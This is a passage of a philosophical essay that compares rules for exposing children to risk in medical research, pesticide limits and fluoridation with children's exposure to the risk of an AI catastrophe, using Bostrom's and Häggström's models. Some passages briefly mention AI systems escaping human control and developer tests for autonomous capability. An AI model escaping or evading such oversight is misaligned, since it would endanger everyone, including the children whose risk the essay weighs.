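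Van de Poel treats his conditions as obligations that weightier moral reasons can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist, so these failures do not prove that developing frontier AI is wrong. *New Technologies as Social Experiments*, a 2016 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, asks whether some conditions are essential and others dispensable, and doubts that markets in digital products could adopt the framework without large cultural and political change.

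A deeper problem with using the framework for this purpose is that it relies on making small mistakes early and learning from them, which fails if the first serious mistake is fatal. Van de Poel was also wary of spectacular scenarios. He mentions "grey goo", the idea that tiny self-copying robots might consume all the matter on the planet, as a distraction from likelier problems with nanotechnology. Mollen suggests that worries about machine superintelligence may be a similar distraction. So two of the main defenders of treating new technology as an experiment on the public give the argument about AI catastrophe no direct support. Anyone who wants to use their work to support it has to add that this catastrophe, unlike grey goo, is a serious possibility. The December 2024 survey of AI researchers gives some reason to think it is.

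### Research, commerce and pesticides

The Philosophical Disquisitions post asks why nobody demanded a decade of trials before Apple launched the iPhone in 2007, when people would have demanded them for a cancer drug. Perhaps society regulates research more strictly than commerce out of habit. If so, the fact that children exposed to AI risk are not research subjects determines which rules apply to them, but not whether the exposure is acceptable.

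Mollen considers four possible reasons for regulating scientific research more strictly than corporate testing and rejects all of them. Corporate tests can be just as risky as scientific research, often take place in the same settings, and may have the same aims. The difference between university and company researchers is also not clear enough to justify different duties.

Mollen's example of what the gap allows is a study of Facebook users. Facebook changed how many positive or negative posts people saw, to find out whether their own posts would become happier or gloomier. Researchers at Cornell University then worked with the data. Cornell's review board decided that the study didn't need its review because Facebook had already collected the data. Mollen would like stricter rules for companies, but he concedes that consistency could equally mean looser rules for universities. Anyone who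 argues from research to AI faces the same choice, because pointing out a double standard doesn't show which standard is wrong.

US law treats a child's exposure to a pesticide differently inside and outside a study. Part 26 of Title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers research for the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). Its definitions, which appear in J. J. Keller's *Definitions*, closely follow the HHS ones, but its rules on children are stricter. It bans studies that intentionally expose a child to a pesticide, whether the EPA supports them or a company runs them to submit the results to the agency. An exposure counts as intentional if the child would not have had it without taking part in the study. The ban has no exception for small doses or parental consent.

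Children also swallow pesticides with their food, and the EPA sets limits on these. If animals show no ill effects at 10 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the EPA usually divides this by ten because people may be more sensitive than animals, and by ten again because some people are more sensitive than others, which gives 0.1 milligrams. The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 adds another factor of ten for infants and children, which lowers the limit to 0.01 milligrams, unless reliable data show that a different margin is safe for them.

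A shop may sell apple juice that gives a child 0.005 milligrams of a chemical, but a scientist may not give her the same juice to find out how fast her body gets rid of the chemical. The dose is the same, so the danger can't explain the difference. The best explanation is probably that the scientist uses the child, whereas the shop just sells her a drink. Still, a ban is a blunt way to express this, since such a study might have led to a better limit on the chemical. The difference seems to come partly from principle and partly from the scandals that shaped research ethics.

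The rules on juice are more relevant to AI than the ban because they protect children whom nobody has enrolled. They are also stricter for children than for adults. When a pesticide may cause cancer, the EPA generally treats a lifetime risk of about one in a million as negligible. Even a 1% chance of an AI catastrophe, towards the low end of the answers in the 2024 survey, is ten thousand times that. Societies do not usually protect children this strictly, however. Traffic kills many children, but nobody builds roads with a tenfold margin of safety for them.

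Under the test for relevant differences, the absence of enrolment weakens the argument from research because it removes one reason for the ceiling on risk. Someone who thinks the ceiling exists only to stop people from using children should reject the argument. Someone who also cares how much a child can lose might accept a higher ceiling than the one for research, perhaps closer to the risks that people accept from food or traffic. A 1% chance of catastrophe would still be far above that ceiling unless the children stood to gain enough in return. A one-in-a-billion chance might not be. People who disagree about which estimate is right disagree about the size of the risk, which would be the same if the children were enrolled.

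## Children cannot leave or be kept out

Nobody enrolled the six-year-old in Peru in anything, so nobody can withdraw her. In the asthma trial, the review board bases its approval on a forecast of what the drug will do, and being able to leave protects children if that forecast is wrong.

### How exit limits harm

Suppose researchers plan to give a drug to 200 children. They expect one child in 1,000 to have a serious reaction, but the true figure is one in 20. If they treat all 200, about ten will have a serious reaction. If they treat the children a few at a time and stop at the third reaction, they will treat about 60 on average, and about seven fewer children will have a serious reaction. If the forecast had been right, this precaution would almost never have stopped the trial early, because the chance of three reactions among 200 children would have been about one in 1,000.

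Researchers call a policy like this a stopping rule. Many trials also have a data and safety monitoring board, an independent committee that reviews the results as they come in and advises on whether to continue. Parents don't have to wait for the committee. A mother who distrusts the forecast can refuse to enroll her son, and if he sleeps badly after the second dose, she can withdraw him without proving that the drug is to blame.

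Because a parent can withdraw her child from a trial, she never has to commit the child to all of it. In effect, she agrees to one dose at a time. This is part of why it seems acceptable for her to agree to a small risk on the child's behalf. However, withdrawing can't remove a drug already in the child's blood, and it comes too late to prevent a harm that appears years afterwards.

A mother can refuse to enroll her daughter in a study, but she can't opt her out of the risk from AI. Keeping her daughter away from chatbots wouldn't change the chance of a catastrophe. A family that worries about a chemical factory can move house, but moving wouldn't protect them from human extinction. Governments can't keep children out either. If Peru banned AI companies from its territory, its children would still face the risk from models that companies develop in California. The companies could stop developing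 these models, but a parent can't make them stop.

Spruit, van de Poel and Doorn (2016), in *Informed Consent in Asymmetrical Relationships*, discuss consent to the risks of nanomaterials. They allow that someone who goes along with the people around her may still be choosing for herself, if she has thought about it and could have done otherwise. But they add that reflection "cannot compensate for an absence of alternatives". A parent might read everything about AI risk and decide that she is comfortable with her child's exposure to it. She still wouldn't have given permission, because her child would have been exposed even if she had decided the opposite.

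### Why everyone can't have a veto

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* describes the consent requirement in medicine as giving a veto to a single non-expert, the patient or research participant. Her veto is harmless to others because it stops only what would happen to her. If a project that affects a whole town needs everyone's consent, one person's veto stops it for everyone.

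The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argued in 2006 that informed consent doesn't transfer from medicine to projects that affect a whole group together. Unanimous agreement becomes less likely as the group grows. If each of 1,000 residents has a 99.9% chance of agreeing to a new bridge, independently of the others, the chance that all of them agree is about 37%. With 10,000 residents, it falls to about one in 22,000. Among eight billion people, even if each had only a one-in-a-billion chance of objecting, the chance of unanimity would be about one in 3,000. These figures assume that nobody refuses in the hope of being paid to change their mind.

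In Häggström's account of the dilemma, giving everyone a veto would in effect prohibit any project that affects many people, and would have halted the technological progress that made societies rich. Hansson holds that anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because it "leaves individuals without the right to opt out". Spruit and colleagues note that Hansson thinks consent could work for individual purchases and for workers. A shopper, for example, can decline a sunscreen that contains nanoparticles. Similarly, a parent can meaningfully agree to her son using a chatbot for homework, but not to the risk that its successors will kill him.

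A universal veto also protects people unevenly. Anyone could block an action that might harm them, but someone whom the action would have saved could not insist on it. This is awkward if the veto is meant to stop people from risking a child's life without permission, because a stranger could veto the project that would have cured her.

Häggström thinks the closest analogy in the literature is perhaps geoengineering, the deliberate alteration of the Earth's climate, and cites Wong's 2016 discussion of consent to it. If one country cooled the planet by spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere, no family elsewhere could opt out. Society could still reverse the cooling, because the particles fall out of the air within a few years once the spraying stops, although the rapid warming that followed could also do harm. People might not be able to reverse the release of an AI system that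 had escaped human control.

Asveld (2006), in *Informed consent in the fields of medical and technological practice*, finds that consent works differently outside medicine, even leaving aside the number of people affected. Most people accept the aim of medicine, which is health, but they often dispute the aim of a technology. She quotes opponents of the 3G phone network who dismissed its masts as "games-antennas for addicted consumers". Patients have also accepted the basics of medicine by the time they see a doctor, so the consent procedure mainly has to protect them from deception and coercion. Because doctors test treatments under controlled conditions, they tend to describe the risks in similar ways. Patients only have to decide whether the risk is worth taking, and they are the authority on that. With a new technology, experts disagree about how large the risk is.

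Asveld concludes that decisions about technology need more debate than medical decisions, including debate about aims, but that the individual's judgement should be less decisive. Her description fits AI well. She limits the layperson's authority because nobody can cleanly separate how large a risk is from whether it is acceptable. That is just as true of a company's chief executive, so it gives developers no special authority to decide. Asveld also takes current medicine and engineering as given, but acknowledges that respect for people's autonomy might require changing them.

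Häggström shares these doubts about the medical model, but he argues that AI companies still need collective consent through democratic means to proceed. This raises separate questions about who could agree for children.

### When researchers may go without consent

Defenders of AI development might reply that companies did nothing wrong by not asking eight billion people for consent, since nobody can have a duty to do the impossible. Medical researchers have had to consider a similar excuse, because some of their trials also affect groups whose members cannot opt out.

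In a cluster-randomised trial, researchers assign whole groups, such as villages, schools or hospital wards, to receive an intervention or not. They might run anti-smoking advertisements in ten towns and compare those towns with ten others. Neither residents nor people driving through can easily avoid the advertisements. *The Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012) was the first internationally recognised guidance on such trials. A panel of 19 people agreed on it without substantive dissent.

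Under the Ottawa Statement, researchers must obtain consent unless an ethics committee waives it. The committee may waive it only if the researchers show that the study would not be feasible otherwise and that its interventions and data collection pose no more than minimal risk. Weijer and colleagues argue that wanting to avoid the trouble of asking people for consent is not a good reason to randomise by cluster.

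*Waiver of informed consent in clinical research* (Siriwardana, Smyth and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 14 other guidelines, one international, one from the European Union and 12 national, and found both conditions in all of them. No guideline that defines infeasibility counts inconvenience as enough.

Researchers who can't get consent may go ahead without it only if the risks are small. A competent adult can agree to a fairly dangerous trial, but if researchers can't ask her, they may expose her to no more than the risks of daily life.

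### What gatekeepers can do

Someone else might be able to agree for the group. Researchers use the term "gatekeeper" for a person or body, such as a headteacher or a mayor, that can give them access to a group. Some early writers on cluster trials, and guidance from the UK's Medical Research Council, let gatekeepers accept an intervention on behalf of everyone in the group. The council conceded that this was not "truly equivalent" to individual consent but thought it might be the best protection available.

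Gallo, Weijer and colleagues (2012), in *What is the role and authority of gatekeepers in cluster randomized trials*, rejected the idea that a gatekeeper, such as a village mayor, can consent for the members of a group. Proxies normally decide for people who can't decide for themselves, and have authority partly because they know and care about those people. Most villagers can decide for themselves, and the mayor barely knows them. Gallo and colleagues conclude that a gatekeeper's agreement isn't enough for a study to proceed unless it qualifies for a waiver of consent. The Ottawa Statement takes the same position. A gatekeeper with legitimate authority may let researchers into the group after weighing what the study would mean for it, but the researchers must still ask each participant for consent.

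Small children can't decide for themselves, so only part of this argument applies to them. The mayor still doesn't know the village's four-year-olds, while their parents do. Gallo and colleagues describe a Canadian trial of an exercise programme in primary schools in which principals agreed for their schools and teachers agreed for their pupils. Parents could refuse to let researchers assess their children or collect data on them, but the children still did the exercises. This seems fine for a few extra minutes of exercise, but it would not be for an experimental drug.

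A gatekeeper can also refuse to let a group take part, or withdraw it after a trial has started, though the withdrawal may damage the study. A village can therefore leave as a group even when individual villagers cannot. No official has that power over the risk of an AI catastrophe, because a country that stopped developing AI would still be exposed to AI developed elsewhere.

The guidance is due for revision. In *Gaps in the Ottawa Statement*, Goldstein, du Toit and colleagues (2025) examined 53 publications that engaged with the Statement and identified 24 gaps. The unsettled questions include when cluster trials need stopping rules or a monitoring board, when children must assent, and what researchers owe to bystanders, such as people outside a dengue trial who are affected by its mosquitoes. Goldstein, Shaw and colleagues (2026) still described the update as forthcoming in January 2026.

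Practice is looser than the guidance. The January paper looked at trials that introduce an intervention to one cluster after another in random order. Among the reports that mentioned patients' consent, almost half said the researchers had waived or not obtained it, often without a clear reason. *Informed Consent in Pragmatic Trials*, a survey of trials published from 2014 to 2019, found that only 7% reported a waiver or no consent, but that the reasons given fell short of the international minimum criteria. Such lapses show that ethics committees sometimes apply the standard loosely, but they are not evidence that a higher risk would be acceptable.

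*Revising ethical guidance for the evaluation of programmes and interventions* makes a more principled objection, that the Ottawa Statement is a poor fit for programmes that would go ahead with or without a study. If a government is going to bring a programme to every village but can't reach them all at once, there is little wrong with letting researchers randomise the order. Weijer and a colleague have replied that randomising changes what happens to people and so still needs review. The objection is reasonable for researchers who only study a programme, but it does not excuse whoever decided to introduce it. An economist who measures how a new AI model affects jobs is like the researchers, while the company that released the model is more like the government.

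### Emergencies

One kind of research, on patients in emergencies, allows more than minimal risk without consent. A patient may arrive at hospital unconscious and close to death, with no relative in reach and only poor treatments available. The US Food and Drug Administration issued a rule for such cases, *Protection of Human Subjects; Informed Consent* (1996), and called it a "narrow exception". The current rule on eCFR allows a trial only if treatment has to begin before researchers could feasibly get consent from the patient's legal representative, and if they had no reasonable way to identify likely patients in advance. Participation must also offer the patient the prospect of direct benefit.

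Michigan State University's *HRPP Manual Section 6-9-E*, a guide for the university's researchers, says this rule appears to conflict with the federal rules that limit waivers to minimal-risk research. It adds that researchers must consult the community and disclose the study to it, so that in essence the community consents.

The impracticability of getting consent has therefore helped to raise the permitted risk, but never by itself. The danger of the experimental treatment is justified because it might save the same patient's life, so its net risk may be zero or less. A healthy six-year-old is in a different position from the unconscious patient, because her parents are awake and there is time to ask them. This is true even if, as a defender of AI could say, everyone is in a life-threatening situation, since everyone eventually dies, and AI might help.

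### Fluoride in drinking water

Gallo and colleagues mention water treatment as an example of an intervention that reaches a whole group. Many towns add fluoride to their water to prevent tooth decay. The fluoride reaches nearly every child who drinks tap water, including babies whose formula is made with it, and nobody asks the parents' permission.

The US government recommends 0.7 milligrams of fluoride per litre. In 2024 its National Toxicology Program concluded with moderate confidence that exposure above 1.5 milligrams per litre is associated with lower IQ in children, but found too little evidence to say whether 0.7 milligrams has any such effect. Supporters of fluoridation can therefore say that nobody has shown harm at the recommended level, while opponents can reply that 1.5 is only about twice 0.7, a much thinner margin than the factor of ten that the EPA adds to protect children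 from pesticides.

In September 2024 a federal judge, Edward Chen, ruled that fluoridation at the recommended level posed an unreasonable risk to children and that the EPA had to respond. He did not conclude that the water was certainly harmful. The EPA appealed. Utah and Florida banned fluoridation in 2025, and elsewhere states and local authorities mostly decide. Whether an American child drinks fluoridated water in 2026 therefore depends largely on where she lives.

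Under this patchwork, there are still ways to avoid fluoride even when nobody asks each family. Parents can buy bottled water or a suitable filter, although that is harder for poor families. A town can turn off the equipment without waiting for everyone to agree. Researchers can compare children in towns with and without fluoride, and if they find that it lowers IQ, children born later can avoid the harm.

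Many people who accept water fluoridation must think it can be right to expose a child to some risk without her parents' permission. This makes fluoridation a good counterexample to the claim that every exposure needs individual consent. But it is a poor precedent for accepting a 1% chance that everyone dies, because its supporters believe the risk is very small, and a town can stop fluoridating if it turns out to be wrong.

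### When everyone is harmed at once

A contaminated medicine and a weak dam might each threaten 100,000 children. The medicine would give each child a 1% chance of dying, independently of the others, while the dam would have a 1% chance of bursting and killing all of them. Each danger would cause 1,000 deaths on average, and each parent would face a 1% risk to her own child. A limit on the risk to each child, like the ceiling in research, therefore treats the two dangers alike.

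Doctors can learn that the medicine is deadly in time to spare most of the children, but deaths below the dam come too late to serve as a warning. Of the first 1,000 children who take the medicine, about ten will die, and the chance that none will is about one in 23,000. If doctors stop at the third death, they will have given the medicine to about 300 children on average instead of 100,000. The children below the dam will be fine until it bursts, and then all 100,000 will die at once, so a rule to stop at the third death would be useless.

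A long safe period isn't much evidence about this kind of risk either. If the dam has a 1% chance of bursting each year, it has about a 90% chance of lasting ten years, so ten years without a burst are almost as likely as they would be if the dam were perfectly safe. They would be good evidence against a 30% annual risk, because a dam with that risk has less than a 3% chance of lasting ten years. Similarly, the absence of an AI catastrophe so far is evidence against the highest estimates of the risk from existing models, but hardly any evidence against a risk of 1%. It is even weaker evidence about more capable models that nobody has built yet.

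Small risks add up when they are repeated. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson has said that he would accept a 2% chance of extinction from continued AI development, because AI might help humanity survive other threats. Häggström warns against accepting such a risk separately for each new model. If 35 releases each carried a 2% risk, humanity would have slightly less than an even chance of surviving them all. This calculation overstates the danger if the risks overlap, since whatever made one model safe might make the next one safe too. Even so, a parent whose child is in a trial can reconsider before every dose, but has no such chance before each AI release.

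Häggström also calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to 8,000 deaths on average. He gives this figure serious weight but doesn't treat it as decisive, because decision theorists still disagree about how to handle tiny probabilities of enormous harm. A parent has less need to settle that dispute, because a one-in-a-million risk to her child is small regardless of how many other people would die.

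An AI catastrophe may be less sudden than a burst dam, because smaller disasters could come first and give people time to react. In some drug trials, doctors monitor liver enzymes, which can reveal damage before a patient feels ill. AI companies try to do something similar by testing models for dangerous abilities. Häggström describes the first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from 2023, which covered four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and the ability to act autonomously. The company rated each model from low to critical in each area, used the worst rating as the overall one, and had rules about which models it could release.

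OpenAI's rules are the nearest thing in AI development to a stopping rule, and they are better than nothing. In a drug trial, rising liver enzymes are a useful warning because doctors know what happened to earlier patients whose levels rose. But nobody has watched an AI catastrophe develop, so nobody knows which test results would precede one, or by how long. Häggström adds that no finite set of tests can cover every situation a model will meet in use. OpenAI also wrote the rules for itself, whereas parents can withdraw their children from a drug trial whatever the drug company thinks of the results.

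### How the lack of exit affects the argument

Under the test for relevant differences, children's inability to leave strengthens the argument from research. Every reason for the ceiling still applies, because a child who can't leave has no less to lose. Children also can't refuse or withdraw, and in research those options help make a parent's permission acceptable even for small risks.

Children's inability to leave matters most when the risk is a little above minimal, because a parent might have agreed to that risk in a trial she could withdraw her child from. It hardly matters to anyone who puts the chance of catastrophe at 1% or more, because a parent couldn't accept so large a net risk even in a trial her child could leave. It also matters little to someone who puts the chance at one in a billion. The rules for cluster trials allow researchers to expose people to a minimal risk when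 asking them is impossible, and by that standard AI developers would have a reasonable excuse for not asking.

Hansson's argument doesn't show that a parent or anyone else could authorise the risk to children, but it makes the lack of authorisation less damning. If nobody could get everyone's permission for a bridge either, the lack of permission doesn't distinguish AI from a bridge. The two differ in the size of the danger, and people can close a bridge when cracks appear.

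## The same children bear the risk and stand to benefit

A child who drinks fluoridated water bears any risk from the fluoride but also gets stronger teeth. Children with leukaemia who give extra bone marrow for research take a risk without benefiting, because any new knowledge will help later patients. The low limit on research risk exists for research like the bone marrow study. When a study may help the children who take part, the US rules let parents accept far more risk.

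Defenders of AI can say that it belongs with the studies that may benefit the children enrolled, because the children who might die in an AI catastrophe are the same children whose cancers AI might cure. If so, anyone who argues from research to AI has taken the risk limit from the wrong category, studies that offer their participants no direct benefit. This objection is more serious than the objection that children aren't enrolled in anything, because it concerns how much they stand to lose on balance, and not only whether someone is using them.

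### When a child's own benefit can justify a risk

Section 46.405 of the federal rules covers research that carries more than minimal risk but offers each child the prospect of direct benefit. HHS funds such a study only if a review board finds that the expected benefit to the children justifies the risk, and that the balance of benefit and risk is at least as favourable to them as in the available alternatives.

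The rule sets no maximum risk. Suppose a girl has a heart defect that will probably kill her within a year, and an experimental operation has a 20% chance of killing her and an 80% chance of giving her a normal life. A board could allow the operation and her parents could agree to it, although no board would allow a 20% chance of death in a study done for other children's sake. If surgeons already had an established operation that worked as well and killed only 5% of patients, the board would have to refuse the experimental one, even though it would still be much better for her than no operation.

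The FDA's draft guidance *Ethical Considerations for Clinical Investigations of Medical Products Involving Children* (2022) explains that researchers need less rigorous evidence to establish a prospect of direct benefit than to confirm that a drug works. They can also begin a study in children before anyone has shown that the treatment works in adults.

Binik argues that a study's possible benefit to a child must be reasonable in relation to its risk. Early writers on research ethics, such as Henry Beecher, saw few problems with any study that might help the child, as long as a parent agreed. But a trial that offers a child some benefit can still be wrong if she would do much better with ordinary treatment, or if the researchers add highly invasive procedures only to answer their own research question.

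Taken literally, the definition of direct benefit probably excludes a cure that AI discovers. A direct benefit comes from the procedure itself, and training a model doesn't itself improve anyone's health. The child benefits later, when someone uses the model to design a drug. But the rules set aside such benefits because they usually go to other people, and in this case they may go to the same child. In many scenarios, the catastrophe is also a later effect of using the technology, so a reading strict enough to exclude the cure might exclude the danger too. It seems fairer to count both the cure and the danger.

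### What children might gain

The bioethicists Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024) argue in *AI and the falling sky* that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms and from AI's benefits. They mention AlphaFold, which by 2020 could predict the three-dimensional shapes of proteins with high accuracy. Most drugs work by binding to proteins, so these predictions may speed up the search for new drugs. Researchers have also used AI to find two antibiotics, halicin and abaucin, that kill some of the worst disease-causing bacteria. Jecker and colleagues think benefits on this scale are at least as likely as an AI catastrophe, and that slowing AI development may deprive people of those benefits.

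The philosopher Nick Bostrom expects far greater benefits. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise prove fatal, whereas critics of AI companies often compare it to Russian roulette. Bostrom's patient has severe heart disease and expects to live several more months. An operation might kill him at once, but if it succeeds he will have many more years in better health. Bostrom argues that humanity is in a similar position because about 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure their diseases and reverse ageing.

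His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. The average person alive today has about 40 years left. If medicine could hold everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07%, people would live another 1,400 years on average. Launching now would then raise life expectancy if the chance of it killing everyone was below 97%, because 3% of 1,400 years is about 40 years. If success added only 20 years, the cut-off would fall to 33%. Binder (2021), in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, though people who care mainly about their own survival should accept more.

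Bostrom's model leaves out future generations, whose loss is much of why extinction is worse than other disasters. When he posted *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* online, he said that finding the best timeline all things considered would require considering other important factors. One reader on the LessWrong forum objected that such calculations also omit what people want for their children and for the world. In *Full speed ahead*, Häggström goes further and calls Bostrom's position a form of accelerationism that he finds abhorrent in present circumstances. Häggström is 58, so by Bostrom's reckoning he has more reason than a child does to want superintelligence soon.

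The comparison with surgery fits the direct-benefit rule well, since the patient who takes the risk also stands to benefit. But a healthy six-year-old is more like a girl with a gene that will kill her at 76 than a heart patient with months to live. Surgeons could operate on the girl now, with a 10% chance of killing her and a 90% chance that she lives to 106. Few parents would agree, and hardly any surgeon would suggest it, because she could have the operation at 20 or 50, when it may be safer and she can decide for herself.

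Children would also share the danger more equally than the benefits. Jecker and colleagues point out that about 90% of people in Mozambique had no internet access in 2018, and that people from poorer countries are often missing from the data behind medical AI. A catastrophe would reach a child in Mozambique as surely as a child in California, but an expensive new gene therapy might not. The direct-benefit rule requires a benefit to the child who bears the risk, so a large average gain for the world's children would not be enough if her own gain was small.

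### An illustration with a child and an adult

Suppose a child has 70 years left to live and an adult has ten. If superintelligence succeeds, each gets 30 more years. If it fails, both die immediately. In this illustration, the child would lose 70 years and the adult ten, so the same risk can look very different at different ages.

| | Child | Adult |
|---|---|---|
| Years left without superintelligence | 70 | 10 |
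| Years left if it succeeds now | 100 | 40 |
| Highest risk worth taking (break-even) | 30% | 75% |
| Expected years if the launch is now, at 10% risk | 90 | 36 |
| Expected years if the launch is in ten years, at 5% risk | 95.5 | 10 |

The break-even risk is the gain in years divided by the total years after success, or 30/100 for the child and 30/40 for the adult. At a 10% risk, both do better with an immediate launch than with none. The child does better still if everyone waits ten years, because she is sure of those years and then has a 95% chance of 90 more, for an expected total of 95.5. The adult dies before the delayed launch.

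The example assumes that both people live as long as expected unless AI changes their lifespan. It also assumes that treatments reach everyone as soon as superintelligence succeeds, that only people alive at that moment benefit, that a year of life has the same value whenever it is lived, and that nothing else changes during the wait. Assuming immediate treatment favours the adult. If treatments took ten years to pass clinical trials and reach patients, the adult would gain nothing from an immediate launch and should accept no risk, while the child would be hardly affected.

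The larger the gain from superintelligence, the more the young and the old should agree about whether to build it, but the more they have at stake when they disagree about when. If success gave everyone 1,400 years, the break-even risk would be 95% for the child and 99.3% for the adult. The same ten-year delay, however, would raise the child's expected years from 1,260 to 1,340 and cut the adult's from 1,260 to ten.

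In these calculations, a life's value is proportional to its length. Bostrom concedes that most people don't think this way, since few would accept a coin flip between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying immediately. In his more cautious models, each extra year is worth somewhat less than the one before. With a similar curve, in which a life's value is proportional to its length raised to the power 0.74, the break-even risk in the example falls from 30% to about 23% for the child and from 75% to about 64% for the adult.

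Some people would discount the extra years much more heavily, holding what Bostrom calls the "full cup" view that dying before about 70 is bad but living far beyond it is not much better. On this view, a child who already expects to live to 76 would gain little from longer life and could lose nearly everything, so only a large improvement in the quality of her life could justify much risk. Bostrom accepts that the view would favour a much later launch, but he rejects the view itself. He thinks people undervalue a long old age because they associate it with illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He also cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year for excellent health.

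This is a good reply to anyone who thinks old people have little to live for. It is weaker support for letting a parent risk a child's first 70 years for a chance at a thousand more. The direct-benefit rule requires the benefit to justify the risk, but it does not make average life-years the test. A review board would be very unlikely to approve a drug that killed nine healthy children in ten, even if the tenth lived for 1,400 years. Bostrom's average would still favour the drug, by 140 years to 70. Comparing averages is therefore a lenient way to apply the rule to AI.

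### Whether the benefits need the danger

Under component analysis, which the FDA recommends for trials involving children, the benefits of one procedure cannot justify the risks of another. A company that wants to use AlphaFold's benefits to justify the risk of a catastrophe therefore has to show that both come from the same component. They don't seem to, because AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins, and people can use it without handing AI development over to AI systems, which is the step that worries Hubinger.

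In the example, suppose specialised medical AI could deliver 20 of the 30 extra years without any risk of catastrophe. The child would then have 90 years and the adult 30 without superintelligence, which would add only ten more for each. The child's break-even risk would fall from 30% to 10%, and the adult's from 75% to 25%. Crediting superintelligence with all 30 years would therefore overstate its benefit by 20 years for each of them.

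Jecker and colleagues doubt that anyone can separate the two in practice, because it might be impossible to say whether a particular line of research risks a catastrophe. This is a problem with general-purpose models, since a system that reads medical papers well may also write code well, including code for its successor. But a board doesn't need a perfect boundary to see that some projects, such as the search for new antibiotics, fall clearly on one side of it.

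Bostrom accepts that anti-ageing therapies might come from specialised AI or from medicine without AI, although he finds this more plausible if superintelligence is still decades away. He thinks people who could foresee such a breakthrough should be willing to wait much longer for superintelligence. For example, if they became confident that the rate of age-related decline would fall by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years before launching superintelligence, because most of them could still expect to be alive then.

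Some benefits may not be separable from the risk. Chemotherapy kills cancer cells but also damages healthy ones, and a review board weighs both effects together because the child cannot have one without the other. Similarly, if only superintelligence could reverse ageing, it would be fair to weigh the extra centuries of life against the risk. But the evidence for this benefit is much weaker than the evidence for antibiotics. Estimates of both the benefit and the probability of catastrophe rest on judgement about a system that nobody has built, so anyone who dismisses forecasts of catastrophe as speculation should be equally sceptical of forecasts of 1,400-year lives.

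### Slower development as an alternative

The rule on alternatives may be harder for AI to meet. Bostrom's model of delay weighs the danger that safety research removes before launch against the deaths, during the wait, of people who might have benefited. If the initial risk is 20% and research removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the best launch date under his formula is about eight months away for the average person, who has 40 years left.

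For a child with 70 years left to live instead of 40, the same formula gives a best delay of a little over five years. For someone with ten years left, it gives no delay. Even the child's figure is probably too low, because the formula assumes she has the same one in 70 chance of dying every year. In a rich country, a six-year-old's yearly risk is already well below the 0.07% that Bostrom hopes superintelligence would achieve. Until she is grown up, an early launch would hardly reduce her risk of dying, though it might improve her life in other ways.

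Bostrom recognises that young and healthy people can wait longer than others. His reasons for hurrying mainly concern the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time. He adds that many ethicists give extra weight to helping whoever is worst off, which strengthens the case for speed. This may be reasonable as social policy, but a review board could not weigh an old man's extra years against a child's risk, because only the child's own gains count under the direct-benefit rule.

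Bostrom also observes that the young love their parents and grandparents and may want to hurry AI development for their sake. A child does benefit if her grandmother survives. Doctors sometimes let a child donate bone marrow to a sick sister partly for this reason, but the donor's risk is small. Grandparents also love their grandchildren and may want to wait for their sake, and Bostrom expects the two effects to roughly cancel out.

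One way to slow down is to pause late. Bostrom would move quickly until a system is ready and then pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers can learn most about safety from the actual system. He calls this "swift to harbor, slow to berth". *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a similar trade-off mathematically. Stronger AI can make safety research more productive, and lessons from a late pause have less time to go out of date. In one version of the model, half of what researchers know stops being useful each time AI capability rises by one unit. But a late pause does nothing about the dangers that come before it.

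Some pauses would be worse for children than none. Bostrom lists many ways a pause could backfire. For example, work might move to less scrupulous developers or secret military programmes, or chips and algorithms might keep improving so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. In the illustration, the child gains about a year from waiting even if the risk stays at 10%, because she gets ten safe years first. But if a badly run pause raised the risk above about 11%, an immediate launch would be better for her. A child therefore has a strong interest in a delay that makes AI safer, but almost no interest in one that doesn't.

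Dangers other than AI matter more to the child than to the adult. Jecker and colleagues think nuclear weapons, pandemics and climate change are at least as likely as AI to threaten humanity's existence, and Bostrom hopes that superintelligence could help guard against such threats. If they had a one in 1,000 chance of killing everyone each year, the child would face a risk of almost 7% over her 70 years, and the adult 1% over his ten. Protection from these dangers would benefit the child greatly, and is a better argument for eventually building superintelligence than the prospect of living to 106. It is a weaker argument for hurrying, because ten more years without protection would add only one percentage point to her risk, while the delay in the example removes five.

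A single developer might reasonably reply that a slower path isn't available, because a board can only compare a treatment with alternatives that the child could actually have, and no company can slow the whole industry by itself. The reply is less convincing from the leading companies together, just as hospitals that had all agreed not to stock a standard drug could not call it unavailable. Amodei, Altman and Musk have all supported a slowdown, so at least some of the people who control the pace think a slower one is possible.

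For some children, delaying superintelligence would be much worse than going ahead. A girl with a fatal disease and five years to live could accept up to an 86% risk of death in exchange for 30 more years, and she would die during a ten-year delay. In medical research, a board can approve a dangerous trial for dying children and refuse the same trial for healthy ones, but superintelligence would put the girl and her healthy classmates at risk together. Specialised medical AI might help her without endangering them, if it came in time.

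### Benefits to children as a group

The direct-benefit rule covers benefits to the particular child. Defenders of research with no direct benefit have tried to show that its participants benefit too, and their arguments might seem to make children's exposure to AI risk easier to justify. One argument is that taking part gives children a moral education. Binik retells an example in which a father insists that his reluctant child give blood for a study, to teach him that people should sometimes bear a little pain for others.

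A baby cannot learn the lesson, and Binik adds that even an older child may not connect the needle with a medicine that arrives years later. She also cites Broström and Johansson, who argue that researchers would have to show that such a benefit was significantly likely, not merely possible. Even if a child does learn the lesson, it is unclear how to weigh it. If researchers wanted to take spinal fluid from children with cystic fibrosis and offered moral education in return, a review board could hardly compare that education with the available treatments for the disease.

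AI's non-medical benefits, such as better teaching or higher incomes, are more tangible than a lesson in altruism. But Binik's objection to counting benefits without relating them to particular risks still applies. A good tutor might be worth many hours of a child's time and a lot of her parents' money, but not a 1% chance of her death.

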